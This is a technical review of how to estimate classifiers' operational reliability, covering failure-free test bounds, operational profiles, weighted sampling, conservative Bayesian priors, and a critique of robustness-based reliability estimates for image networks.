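Some methods improved several properties. Combining several models improved every property except the detection of unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning a pretrained model gave the largest gains in robustness to shifts. Adversarial training was the only approach that consistently made models much more robust to attack. On the wildlife photographs, however, it reduced ordinary accuracy and, in the worst cases, calibration and robustness to shifts.

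The study averages the five properties into a "holistic reliability" score, which differs from reliability defined as one minus pmi. A model's score can rise because it resists attacks that never occur in use, even if it misclassifies more of the images that do occur.

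## How much operational testing does a reliability claim need?

To claim with 95% confidence that a classifier's pmi is below some limit b, a tester needs about 3/b random inputs from the operational profile, and the classifier must classify all of them correctly. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 inputs, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. These numbers hold only if the tests are independent, the reference labels are right and the test inputs match actual use. Other evidence about the classifier can reduce the number of tests, but only by as much as an assessor can justify.

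### Counting errors

The direct method is to collect inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used, pick some at random, have people label them and count the classifier's mistakes. This method requires no theory about margins or norm balls. If the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, its pmi is probably close to 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.7% to 6.5%.

A test without errors doesn't mean that the pmi is zero. If the pmi is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

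(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand error-free tests therefore support a limit of 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One error in 10,000 tests raises the 95% limit to 0.047%, and five errors raise it to 0.105%.

If the true pmi is 0.03%, the chance of classifying all of the next 10,000 inputs correctly is only 5%.

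Testers can't carry over a count of failure-free tests after changing the classifier. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how this works for nuclear protection software, which shuts down a reactor when something goes wrong. If a test reveals a failure, engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero. The protection system at the Sizewell B power station in Britain went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a failure probability of 0.1%. A retrained classifier should also start from zero, since even a new random seed can change how a network behaves.

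### Why hunting for faults gives a different answer

Attacks on a classifier search for inputs that make it fail, so that developers can improve it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls this debug testing and compares it to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps going back to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard. Acceptance testing is more like the driving exam, which is meant to resemble ordinary driving and to decide whether the driver is good enough.

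The number of failures in a debug test depends on where the testers looked, so it doesn't estimate the pmi. Zhao's example is E. Adams's old study of nine large IBM software products, in which many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. (Zhao gives the share of such faults as about a third, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives it as over 60%.) Removing 100 of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

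Where nobody is attacking, adversarial examples are probably much like the 5,000-year faults.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. They often test a car on scenarios they expect to be dangerous, and measure how much of the range of possible scenarios they have covered. Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage leaves the probability of a crash in a random scenario unknown, unless developers also know how often each kind of scenario occurs. Debug testing is not always the better way to improve a system either, because random operational tests tend to find the faults that cause failures most often in use.

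### Claims too strong to test

Some systems must fail so rarely that nobody can test them for long enough to confirm it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. They use the rule that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. The rule follows if we consider all failure rates equally plausible before the test, since the chance of m more failure-free hours is then n/(n + m), which is 1/2 when m = n.

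By this rule, claiming even a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies of the system running at once, this would still take more than a century. The classic statements of this limit are two papers from 1993, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli.

Even a classifier with a very low pmi can make mistakes often if a system uses it constantly. A car's camera system that classifies ten frames a second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. With a pmi of one in a million, it makes a mistake about every 28 hours. Many of these mistakes may be harmless, because the car can also use the frames before and after. Establishing even this rate takes three million tests without a mistake.

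### Independent tests and correct labels

The failure-free limit appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the standard assumes that the tests are independent and follow the same distribution as real demands, that testers can detect every failure, and that there are more than 100 tests and no failures. A reactor protection system can nearly meet these assumptions. It returns to the same state after each shutdown, and the right response to an emergency is nearly always to shut down. The assumptions about distribution, independence and failure detection are harder to meet for a classifier.

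Test results are not independent when the inputs come in groups. Suppose a tester takes 3,000 frames from 100 video clips, and the classifier gets either all or none of the frames in a clip right. The test then contains only 100 independent results, so the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3% instead of 0.1%. Picking single frames at random from a whole year of recordings would mostly avoid this problem.

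Wrong labels can create apparent errors or hide real ones. If labelers get one image in 1,000 wrong, a perfect classifier will seem to make about ten mistakes in 10,000 tests. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network disagrees with 0.5% of the test labels, or 50 images. Without rechecking those images, we can't tell how many of the disagreements are the network's mistakes.

Checking every disagreement would remove the false errors, but it would miss any image that the classifier and the labeller got wrong in the same way. If the labels reveal only a share d of the classifier's errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean tests is 3/(dn). With d = 80%, 10,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.0375% instead of 0.03%. This share may be much lower if labellers see the classifier's answer before giving their own.

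### When use differs from the test

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a held-out test set has no theoretical basis as a test of a vision model, because its images aren't a random sample. It also argues, correctly, that no dataset can be large enough to make up for this. Suppose 1% of operational inputs are night-time pictures, the classifier gets half of them wrong, and the test set has none. The test then misses half a percentage point of error, however many images it contains.

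The paper's broader conclusion seems too strong. Accuracy on a non-random test set can be too low, not always too high as the paper maintains. On the balanced test set in the first section, for example, a classifier's error rate was 2.55%, while its pmi at one site was 0.59%. And an engineer with a fixed camera at one site can draw a random sample of its pictures, though only of past ones.

If the profile changes in a known way, the clean tests still support a limit, but a weaker one. Bishop and Povyakalo divide the inputs into classes, with nᵢ clean tests in class i. Let qᵢ be the unknown error rate in that class and pᵢ its share of actual use. The pmi is then the sum of all the pᵢqᵢ. For the clean test to remain plausible at 95% confidence, the error rates must satisfy, to a close and slightly cautious approximation,

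n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ 3.

The worst case puts all the errors where they raise the pmi most for each test they had to escape. That is the class with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ, so

pmi ≤ 3 × the largest pᵢ/nᵢ.

If classes appear in the tests in the same proportions as in use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/n for every class, and the formula becomes 3/n again. Otherwise, the limit rises in proportion to how much the tests under-represent the worst-covered class. For example, 10,000 tests without a failure, spread evenly over ten classes, support a limit of 0.03% if use is evenly spread too. If one class makes up 90% of use but only 10% of the tests, the limit is nine times higher, at 0.27%.

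Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests in five classes, all without an error, which support an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate. The rarest class makes up only 0.2% of the tests, or six tests. If that class rises to 10.2% of use, the limit rises to 4.0% (or 5.1% by the approximate formula). This is because six tests without an error rule out only error rates above 39% in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%.

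Extra tests can guard against such changes in advance. With 300 more tests in the rarest class, the limit stays at or below 0.23% even if any one class gains ten percentage points of use. With 300 more in every class, it stays at 0.1%. But this works only for classes the tester thought of. If a new kind of input makes up 1% of use and the test contained none, we have to allow for the classifier getting every such input wrong. The formula also assumes that the error rate within each class stays the same.

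The mix of inputs matters just as much for language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliability would change with the mix of two reading tests, one of yes/no questions and the other of multiple-choice questions for high-school students. It reports that GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the yes/no questions and 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table shows the averages calculated from these scores for the paper's three mixes.

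| Share of multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 52% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The mixes are invented, not measured from real users. The 55.2% is also doubtful, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues elsewhere rank GPT-4o above two models that scored over 80% on the same questions. But any model with such uneven scores would be far more reliable for some users than for others.

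### Choosing which inputs to label

Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, but labelling them may require an expert or even a biopsy. A tester can use fewer labels by oversampling the inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, then correcting the reliability estimate for the oversampling.

In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) ranked inputs by softmax confidence and split them into the top 80%, the next 10% and the bottom 10%. They took 20% of the sample from the first group and 40% from each of the others. They weighted each group's sample accuracy by the group's share of all inputs to estimate overall accuracy.

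Suppose the true error rates in the three groups are 0.5%, 5% and 30%, so the pmi is 3.9%. A random sample of 200 inputs contains about eight errors on average and gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Taking 40, 80 and 80 inputs from the three groups instead yields about 28 errors and reduces the standard error to 1.1 points. Random sampling would need about 335 labels to be as precise.

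The method does worse than random sampling if confidence doesn't predict errors. If all three groups have an error rate of 3.9%, the estimate is still right on average, but its variance is more than three times that of random sampling, because only 40 labels represent 80% of the inputs. Li and colleagues found the same dependence in MNIST networks. With ordinary training, the variance was 20% to 38% of that of random sampling. When they swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, so that the networks were confidently wrong, it was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling.

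Their preferred method avoids this by picking a sample in which the outputs of the network's last hidden layer are distributed much like those for the full set of operational inputs, instead of looking for errors. In their experiments, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling, although the saving was only about 30% for a network with 98.7% accuracy.

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method that picks test inputs one at a time. Each pick has an 80% chance of favouring inputs that the classifier seems likely to get wrong, and is otherwise random. Each error is then weighted in inverse proportion to the input's chance of selection. If an image was five times as likely to be picked as under random sampling, an error on it counts one fifth as much.

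The table shows results for the version of DeepEST that combines low confidence with distance from the training data. Each sample had 200 labels. A relative precision above 1 means DeepEST's estimates varied less than those from random sampling.

| Data and network | True accuracy | Errors found, random sampling | Errors found, DeepEST | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet5 | 99.1% | 1.9 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
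| MNIST, LeNet5 | 98.7% | 2.8 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet12 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 108.7 | 0.7 |

Each figure comes from only 30 repetitions, so a relative precision between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance. The gains on MNIST are clearly above that range. Guerriero and colleagues also tested the method that Li and colleagues prefer. It was more precise than random sampling in only two of the five cases, so the saving of half the labels may not be typical.

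Later work suggests that no single method suits every task. *DeepSample* (2024) compares eight sampling methods for estimating accuracy in operation. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) report that only some findings from image classifiers carry over to 17 models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Uncertainty was useful for finding errors early, while features from inside the network gave steadier estimates of accuracy, but the results varied a lot between tasks and models.

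These methods work best when there are errors to find. When a claim rests on a test with no failures, favouring doubtful inputs can weaken it. If all 200 inputs in the three-group example pass, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives a limit of 3 × 0.8/40, or 6%, compared with 1.5% for a random sample with no failures. The limit is higher because the tester has checked few of the confident predictions, which are where a very reliable classifier's remaining errors lie.

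### Adding prior evidence

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a classifier before any operational testing, and Bayesian inference can combine these reasons with the test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible value of the pmi, and few assessors could defend one in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the lowest confidence after the test.

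Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to classifiers with two labels. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the pmi is no higher than a strict target t, and wants to claim that it is below a looser limit b. After n clean tests, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n].

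The formula comes from the most sceptical prior. Under this prior, a classifier that meets the target has a pmi of exactly t, where a good classifier is least likely to pass. A classifier that misses the target has a pmi just above b, where an unacceptable classifier is most likely to pass.

For a limit of 0.1% and a target far below it, reaching 95% confidence takes about 750 clean tests if the assessor's prior confidence a is 90%. It takes about 1,560 if a is 80% and about 2,940 if a is 50%, which is close to the 3,000 needed without a prior. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests, so a needs as much scrutiny as the test.

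Salako and Muhammad list evidence that could support a reliability claim, including independent verification, experience with similar systems and robustness analyses. A robustness certificate can therefore contribute to the claim, but somebody still has to judge how much confidence the certificate deserves, and there is no formula for doing so.

### What incomplete records do to the claim

The paper is mainly about what happens when operational records are incomplete. Its example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. A coarse log may record that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure occurred.

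Allowing for two kinds of failure makes no difference to the calculation as long as there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. In one scenario, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the failure probability is below about one in ten billion. The monitor makes 9 × 10^11 correct decisions and then fails once. Getting back to 95% confidence then takes about 10^13 more correct decisions if the calculation allows for two kinds of failure, and about a thousand times fewer if it treats all failures alike. At ten decisions a second, one car would have to drive for 32,000 years in the first case and 32 years in the second.

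The gap arises because a sceptical assessor has to consider monitors whose failures are nearly all of one kind. A good monitor of this design might almost never raise a false alarm, with nearly all its rare failures being missed hazards. If so, one false alarm is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. A calculation that merges the two kinds of failure leaves out this possibility, so its result is too optimistic even though it looks cautious.

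If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never raises false alarms, a single false alarm reduces the lowest possible confidence to zero, and no number of clean tests can restore it. It would then be better to look for evidence that rules out this possibility, such as evidence that similar classifiers always make some errors of each kind.

When the log doesn't record the failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest result. For example, two failures require three calculations because they could be two false alarms, two missed hazards or one of each.

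Other gaps in the records are harder to fix. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash occurs, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. Analysts have to reconstruct that from a simulation, and the method doesn't account for mistakes in the reconstruction.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about this, the lowest possible confidence rose with the number of clean tests at first but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean run might mean only that the car has been driving in easy conditions.

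### What assurance guidance asks for

Assurance means justifying a claim that a system will rarely do harm. Salako and Muhammad describe several assurance standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, because a function isn't good enough for the situation. A classifier that runs as programmed but mislabels a pedestrian seems to fall under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to systems that use AI.

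They also note that assurance methods for machine learning derive a component's requirements, including those for performance and robustness, from the whole system's safety requirements. A robustness certificate is relevant only to the robustness requirements.

For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing can support very strong claims when combined with a thorough examination of the design. If that examination gives 95% confidence that the system has no faults, they estimate that n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. Engineers can then extend the claim in stages. A new aircraft type may need only 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year, when few are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing would support that. Each year of safe operation then supports a claim about the next year.

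They don't think this currently works for neural networks, because nobody understands how a network works internally well enough to be confident that it has no faults. They recommend trusting the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check its actions, ideally ones that engineers can verify by conventional means. A simple, verifiable checking system is harder to build for a self-driving car, since it may need its own neural network to see the road.

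Bloomfield and Rushby associate a failure rate of about 10^−3 with weak assurance, 10^−6 with modest assurance and 10^−9 with strong assurance. Testing a classifier on 3,000 labelled operational inputs without an error can support a claim of 10^−3. A claim of 10^−6 would take three million such inputs without an error, and a claim of 10^−9 would take three billion.

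## Can robustness results be turned into a reliability estimate?

Robustness results can contribute to a reliability estimate, but only when combined with correct labels and the frequencies of inputs in use. The most developed method divides the input space into small cells, tests the classifier inside each one and weights the results by how often inputs from that cell occur in use (the operational profile). The idea is sound, but most cells contain no labelled data. In those cells, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so it can miss most of the errors.

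Such a method could save a lot of labelling. One label can cover thousands of perturbed copies of the same image, whereas supporting a claimed pmi of one in a million by testing alone takes millions of labels.

### Adding up the cells

Zhao and colleagues start from an exact formula. Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from that cell. Then

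pmi = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

This is the same weighted average as in the two-site example in the first section, with cells in place of classes.

The hard part is estimating the two quantities for every cell. On the unit square from the first section, the method works like this:

1. *Choose the cells.* The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart in L∞ distance, so the team uses squares with sides of 0.004, which gives 62,500 of them. No square can then contain two of these data points with different labels, and the team assumes that each square has a single correct label throughout.
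2. *Estimate each cell's share of the profile.* Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. The height of the result at a square's centre, multiplied by the square's area of 0.000016, gives the square's share. This step needs no labels.
3. *Estimate each cell's failure rate.* The classifier labels random points in the square, and the tester counts how many of its answers differ from the correct label. If the square contains a data point, that point supplies the correct label. If the square is empty, the label that the classifier gives most often counts as correct.
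4. *Add up the products.* The method also combines the uncertainties of all the estimates into an upper bound on the pmi.

### Finding rare failures inside a cell

Random sampling is fast enough on the square but too slow where failures are rare. If one point in a million fails, a sample of 10,000 points will contain no failures 99% of the time. For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore use adaptive multilevel splitting. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to neural networks.

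The algorithm measures how close each point comes to failing by subtracting the correct label's score from the highest score of any wrong label. The classifier fails when this difference reaches zero. The algorithm might draw 1,000 random points and set a threshold that 10% of them exceed. It keeps those 100 points, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting any fall below the threshold. It then sets a higher threshold in the same way and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero.

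The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of passing each threshold, a formula that *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives as

P(s > L*) = Π P(s > Lₖ | s > Lₖ₋₁),

where L* is the final threshold. Each stage contributes a factor of 0.1, so a failure rate of one in a million takes about six stages of 1,000 points, plus the random moves. Plain sampling would need about a million points to find a single failure on average.

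The resulting estimates can be extremely small. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the cell method to robots. They report a failure rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ for one MNIST digit with noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. For single images with adversarially trained networks, they report 1.93 × 10⁻²² on MNIST and 1.92 × 10⁻²² on CIFAR-10. The last two figures are almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰. The algorithm stops when the logarithm of its estimate falls below a preset limit, so these two figures probably reflect that limit, and the true rates may be lower.

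All these figures describe random noise around an image whose correct label is known. If there is a 1% chance that a cell has the wrong label, its expected failure rate is about 1%, whether the noise calculation gives 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁹.

### Estimates that contradict the test error

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the square, two artificial two-dimensional datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The upper bounds are for 97.5% confidence.

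| Data | Test error | Average cell failure rate | Estimated pmi | Stated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | – |

The method assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile, in which case the test error directly estimates the pmi. On the square, the test error is 1.80%, more than three times the stated upper bound. In a test of 1,000 points, that would be 18 errors. If the pmi were 0.49%, we would expect about five errors, and the chance of 18 or more would be less than one in 100,000.

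The sparse dataset is an even clearer case. Its operational profile is nearly flat, so the test error, average cell failure rate and pmi should be about the same. The last two are, but the test error is almost ten times higher.

The likely cause is the rule for empty cells. In the earlier example, the true boundary is at 0.55 and the classifier's is at 0.50, so the classifier mislabels a strip covering 5% of the square. In an empty cell inside the strip, it gives the same wrong label everywhere, so the majority vote counts that label as correct and the estimated failure rate is zero. Only empty cells on the classifier's own boundary can show any failures, and with two labels the vote can count at most half of such a cell as wrong. That boundary crosses one column of 250 cells, so with a flat profile, empty cells can contribute at most 0.2% to the estimate.

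A classifier that always answers "red" would do even better. Suppose half the square is green and there are 1,000 labelled points, each in its own cell. The method would find failures only in the 500 or so cells with a green point. With a flat profile, it would estimate a pmi of 0.8%, when the true value is 50%.

Zhao and colleagues state that the voting rule assumes the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. When the classifier gives the same label throughout a cell, it can be right more than half the time only if it is right everywhere in that cell. The assumption therefore rules out errors in any empty cell that doesn't touch the classifier's decision boundary, and these are the errors that robustness tests can't detect.

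### The authors' replies

Zhao and colleagues interpret the low average failure rate on the square as a sign that the classifier is robust. It may well be, but robustness doesn't explain why the classifier makes more mistakes on test points than the upper bound allows. They also accept that the voting assumption is strong if there are regions where the classifier does worse than guessing, and they suggest finding such regions or paying people to label them. Either would help, though paying for labels would make the method ordinary labeled testing again.

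They reply that, for the operational profile, the method can use unlabelled records from similar products, simulations or expert adjustments, and can update the estimate during use. This is one of the method's strengths, but even real records can be misleading. Zhao, writing about language models in 2026, warns that such records may contain few examples of important groups of tasks and only selective feedback.

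Zhao and colleagues also doubt that any other reliability model for deep learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Counting mistakes on a random labelled sample seems to do so, since it doesn't need cells, separation between classes or voting. They object, correctly, that counting takes too many labels when errors are very rare, but in those cases nobody can check the voting assumption by counting either.

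Salako and Muhammad suggest a less ambitious use of robustness results, as evidence for a Bayesian prior. Zhao and colleagues also see their model as a source of such priors. If the prior is too optimistic, the classifier's mistakes in operational testing can correct it.

### A missing square root?

The upper bounds have a problem of their own. According to the paper's formula, the bound is the estimated pmi plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. The printed bounds instead equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the number in the variance column. For the square,

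0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899.

If 0.000004 is the variance, its square root is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.0088, or 0.88%, which is still only half the test error. The same correction gives about 1.6% for the sparse dataset, far below its test error of 8%, and about 0.80% for the dense one, close to its test error of 0.79%.

The column seems more likely to contain standard deviations under the wrong heading, in which case the printed bounds follow correctly from the formula. The bumps in the density estimate have a width of 0.2, so no cell's share can exceed about 0.000064. The shares would have to be uncertain by more than three times their own size for the variance of the total to reach 0.000004.

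Another reason the bounds are far too narrow is that the formula assumes errors in different cells are independent, so that they largely cancel out in the sum. A bump of width 0.2 spans 50 cells, so neighbouring cells share nearly the same error. If the estimated shares near the decision boundary were all 10% too low, the pmi estimate would also be about 10% too low, an error about 60 times the printed margin. Zhao and colleagues say they assume independence mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, and that other partition-based models do the same. They suggest that a Bayesian version could relax this assumption.

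### The workaround for images

A space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions has too many cells to test them all, so Zhao and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can turn those numbers back into an image. They use eight numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divide this smaller space into cells and estimate the profile there. They then test only the cells with the largest shares of the profile, by converting points from each cell back into images and adding random noise.

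The experiments tested 170,000 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the stated times per cell, this would take one machine about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. If the tested cells cover 99% of the profile, a cautious tester has to assume every input in the remaining 1% fails, which adds one percentage point to the pmi.

Dong and colleagues replaced the ranking with random sampling. Each image in the dataset gets a norm ball around its reconstructed version. They draw k of these balls at random, estimate the failure rate λᵢ in each, and compute

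pmi = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the estimated density of the operational profile at that image. The table shows their results for networks with standard and adversarial training.

| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the standard MNIST network, the estimate is 50 times lower than the test error and 77 times lower than the 3.65% from the earlier version of the method. Both versions apparently used the same network, since the training and test errors are the same in both.

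One reason may be that the weighting counts frequency twice. If the images are a random sample from the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear more often among the balls, and multiplying by the density favours them again. The classifier from the first section has an error rate of 0.1% on class A, which makes up 90% of inputs, and 5% on class B. If the two classes occupy equally large regions, the density is nine times higher in A. The formula then gives A a weight of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and B a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it estimates the pmi at 0.16% instead of 0.59%. An equal-weight average of the balls would give the right answer. Dong and colleagues calculated that average for comparison. For MNIST, it was much higher than the weighted estimate, and they attribute the difference to an uneven profile.

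Another reason is that the 70,000 MNIST balls include the 60,000 training images, on which the network's error rate is only 0.51%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error rate on all 70,000 original images is 0.77%, still 16 times the estimate. Reconstructed images may also be easier to classify, since the autoencoder tends to smooth away unusual details.

The CIFAR-10 estimate for the standard network is instead too high, probably because of the noise. Dong and colleagues use a radius of 0.1, which lets every colour value change by up to about 25 steps out of 255. Random noise of that size changes an image by an L2 distance of about 3.2. Hardly any ordinary pictures are that close to a CIFAR-10 test image, so nearly everything within this radius is a photograph with noise added. A standard network misclassifies many such images, but they add to the pmi only if the camera produces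 them.

The two CIFAR-10 rows would mislead an engineer choosing between the networks. Adversarial training cut the estimated pmi by more than two-thirds but nearly doubled the number of mistakes on ordinary test images. Dong and colleagues regard the estimate as more informative than the test error because it covers both robustness and generalisation. That would be a good reason to prefer it where inputs contain a lot of random noise, but not where they resemble the test images.

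### Vehicles and a hospital tool

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on robots. In one study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The network was scored on mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and labels objects, with 1 as a perfect score. Adversarial training lowered this score on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, but the estimated pmi improved.

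The other study used a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the test score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues report that this time the pmi estimate did show that adversarial training can harm reliability, which they attribute to a poor trade-off between robustness and generalisation. So the method can detect a loss of accuracy, but it missed a smaller loss in the underwater study and a doubling of the error rate on CIFAR-10.

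They also checked the method against 100,000 plain random samples on CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The two approaches gave equivalent estimates, which supports the sampling calculation but doesn't test the rule for empty cells or the choice of noise. In the same study, the estimated pmi rose as they increased the perturbation radius. The true pmi doesn't depend on a radius, so the estimate partly measures something else unless the radius matches the variation that occurs in use.

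According to Zhao's 2025 guide to probabilistic robustness, how to turn such evidence rigorously into claims about whole systems is still an open research question. For each application, Zhao asks developers to specify the input distribution, the perturbation distribution, a meaningful radius and an acceptable level of risk.

### Robustness scores for a whole network

Other tools produce a single robustness score for a network or a class without estimating the pmi. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate the probability that a random perturbation of one image causes a misclassification. They sample perturbed copies, record the network's confidence in wrong labels, fit a normal distribution to those values and calculate how often the confidence would be high enough to change the answer. They say this allows formal guarantees about a deployed network's error rate, but that could be true only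 if every error came from a random perturbation of an image the network would otherwise get right.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages this measure over 100 images per class. For a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to 0.04 per pixel, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The same network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, but such errors don't lower the scores because gRoMA skips every image that the network gets wrong before the noise is added.

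The differences between classes are also smaller than the tool's stated margin of error of five percentage points. The aeroplane images came mostly from one model, the Airbus A320-200, so the aeroplane score may not apply to other aircraft. Levy and colleagues stress that the scores require representative samples, and they leave the sampling to experts in the application.

*TestifAI* (2026) instead applies a suite of tests to a network, such as rotating the images, and counts how often the network answers correctly. The count includes images that the network gets wrong even before any alteration, so it avoids gRoMA's problem. But the overall score is the plain average over all tests, so it has the same weakness as a balanced test set when some conditions are more common in use than others. Weighting the tests by the operational profile, as in the cell method, would solve this.

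### Accuracy under random noise

There is a simpler way to use robustness results when inputs in use contain random noise that is missing from the test images. Let A be the accuracy on clean test images, and R the probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified when noise is added. Then

accuracy on noisy images ≥ A × R.

The true accuracy can be slightly higher because noise occasionally corrects a mistake. Zhao and colleagues summarise their approach with a similar formula, reliability = generalisability × robustness. Multiplying works if real use adds noise that the test images lack. If the test images already contain the usual amount of noise, A alone estimates reliability, and multiplying by R counts the noise twice.

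PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, provides both numbers for several training methods. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.1 per pixel. The last two columns are A × R, calculated from the others.

| Training method | A | R at 0.03 | R at 0.1 | A × R at 0.03 | A × R at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
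| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| PGD (standard adversarial training) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| KL-PGD (a variant of PGD) | 87.6% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| AT-PR (adversarial, aimed at random noise) | 86.4% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The three adversarial methods have the highest R at both noise levels. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random perturbations. But at the lower noise level, the network trained on random noise classifies about 93% of all images correctly, at least six percentage points more than any adversarially trained network. Adversarial training has the advantage only at the higher noise level.

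R does not reflect this because it excludes images that the network misclassifies from the start. Zhang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness, and they cite another paper's view that such images should have a robustness of zero. But scoring these images as zero would keep them in the average, which would then be A × R. For PGD at the lower noise level, that is 83.5% instead of 99.6%.

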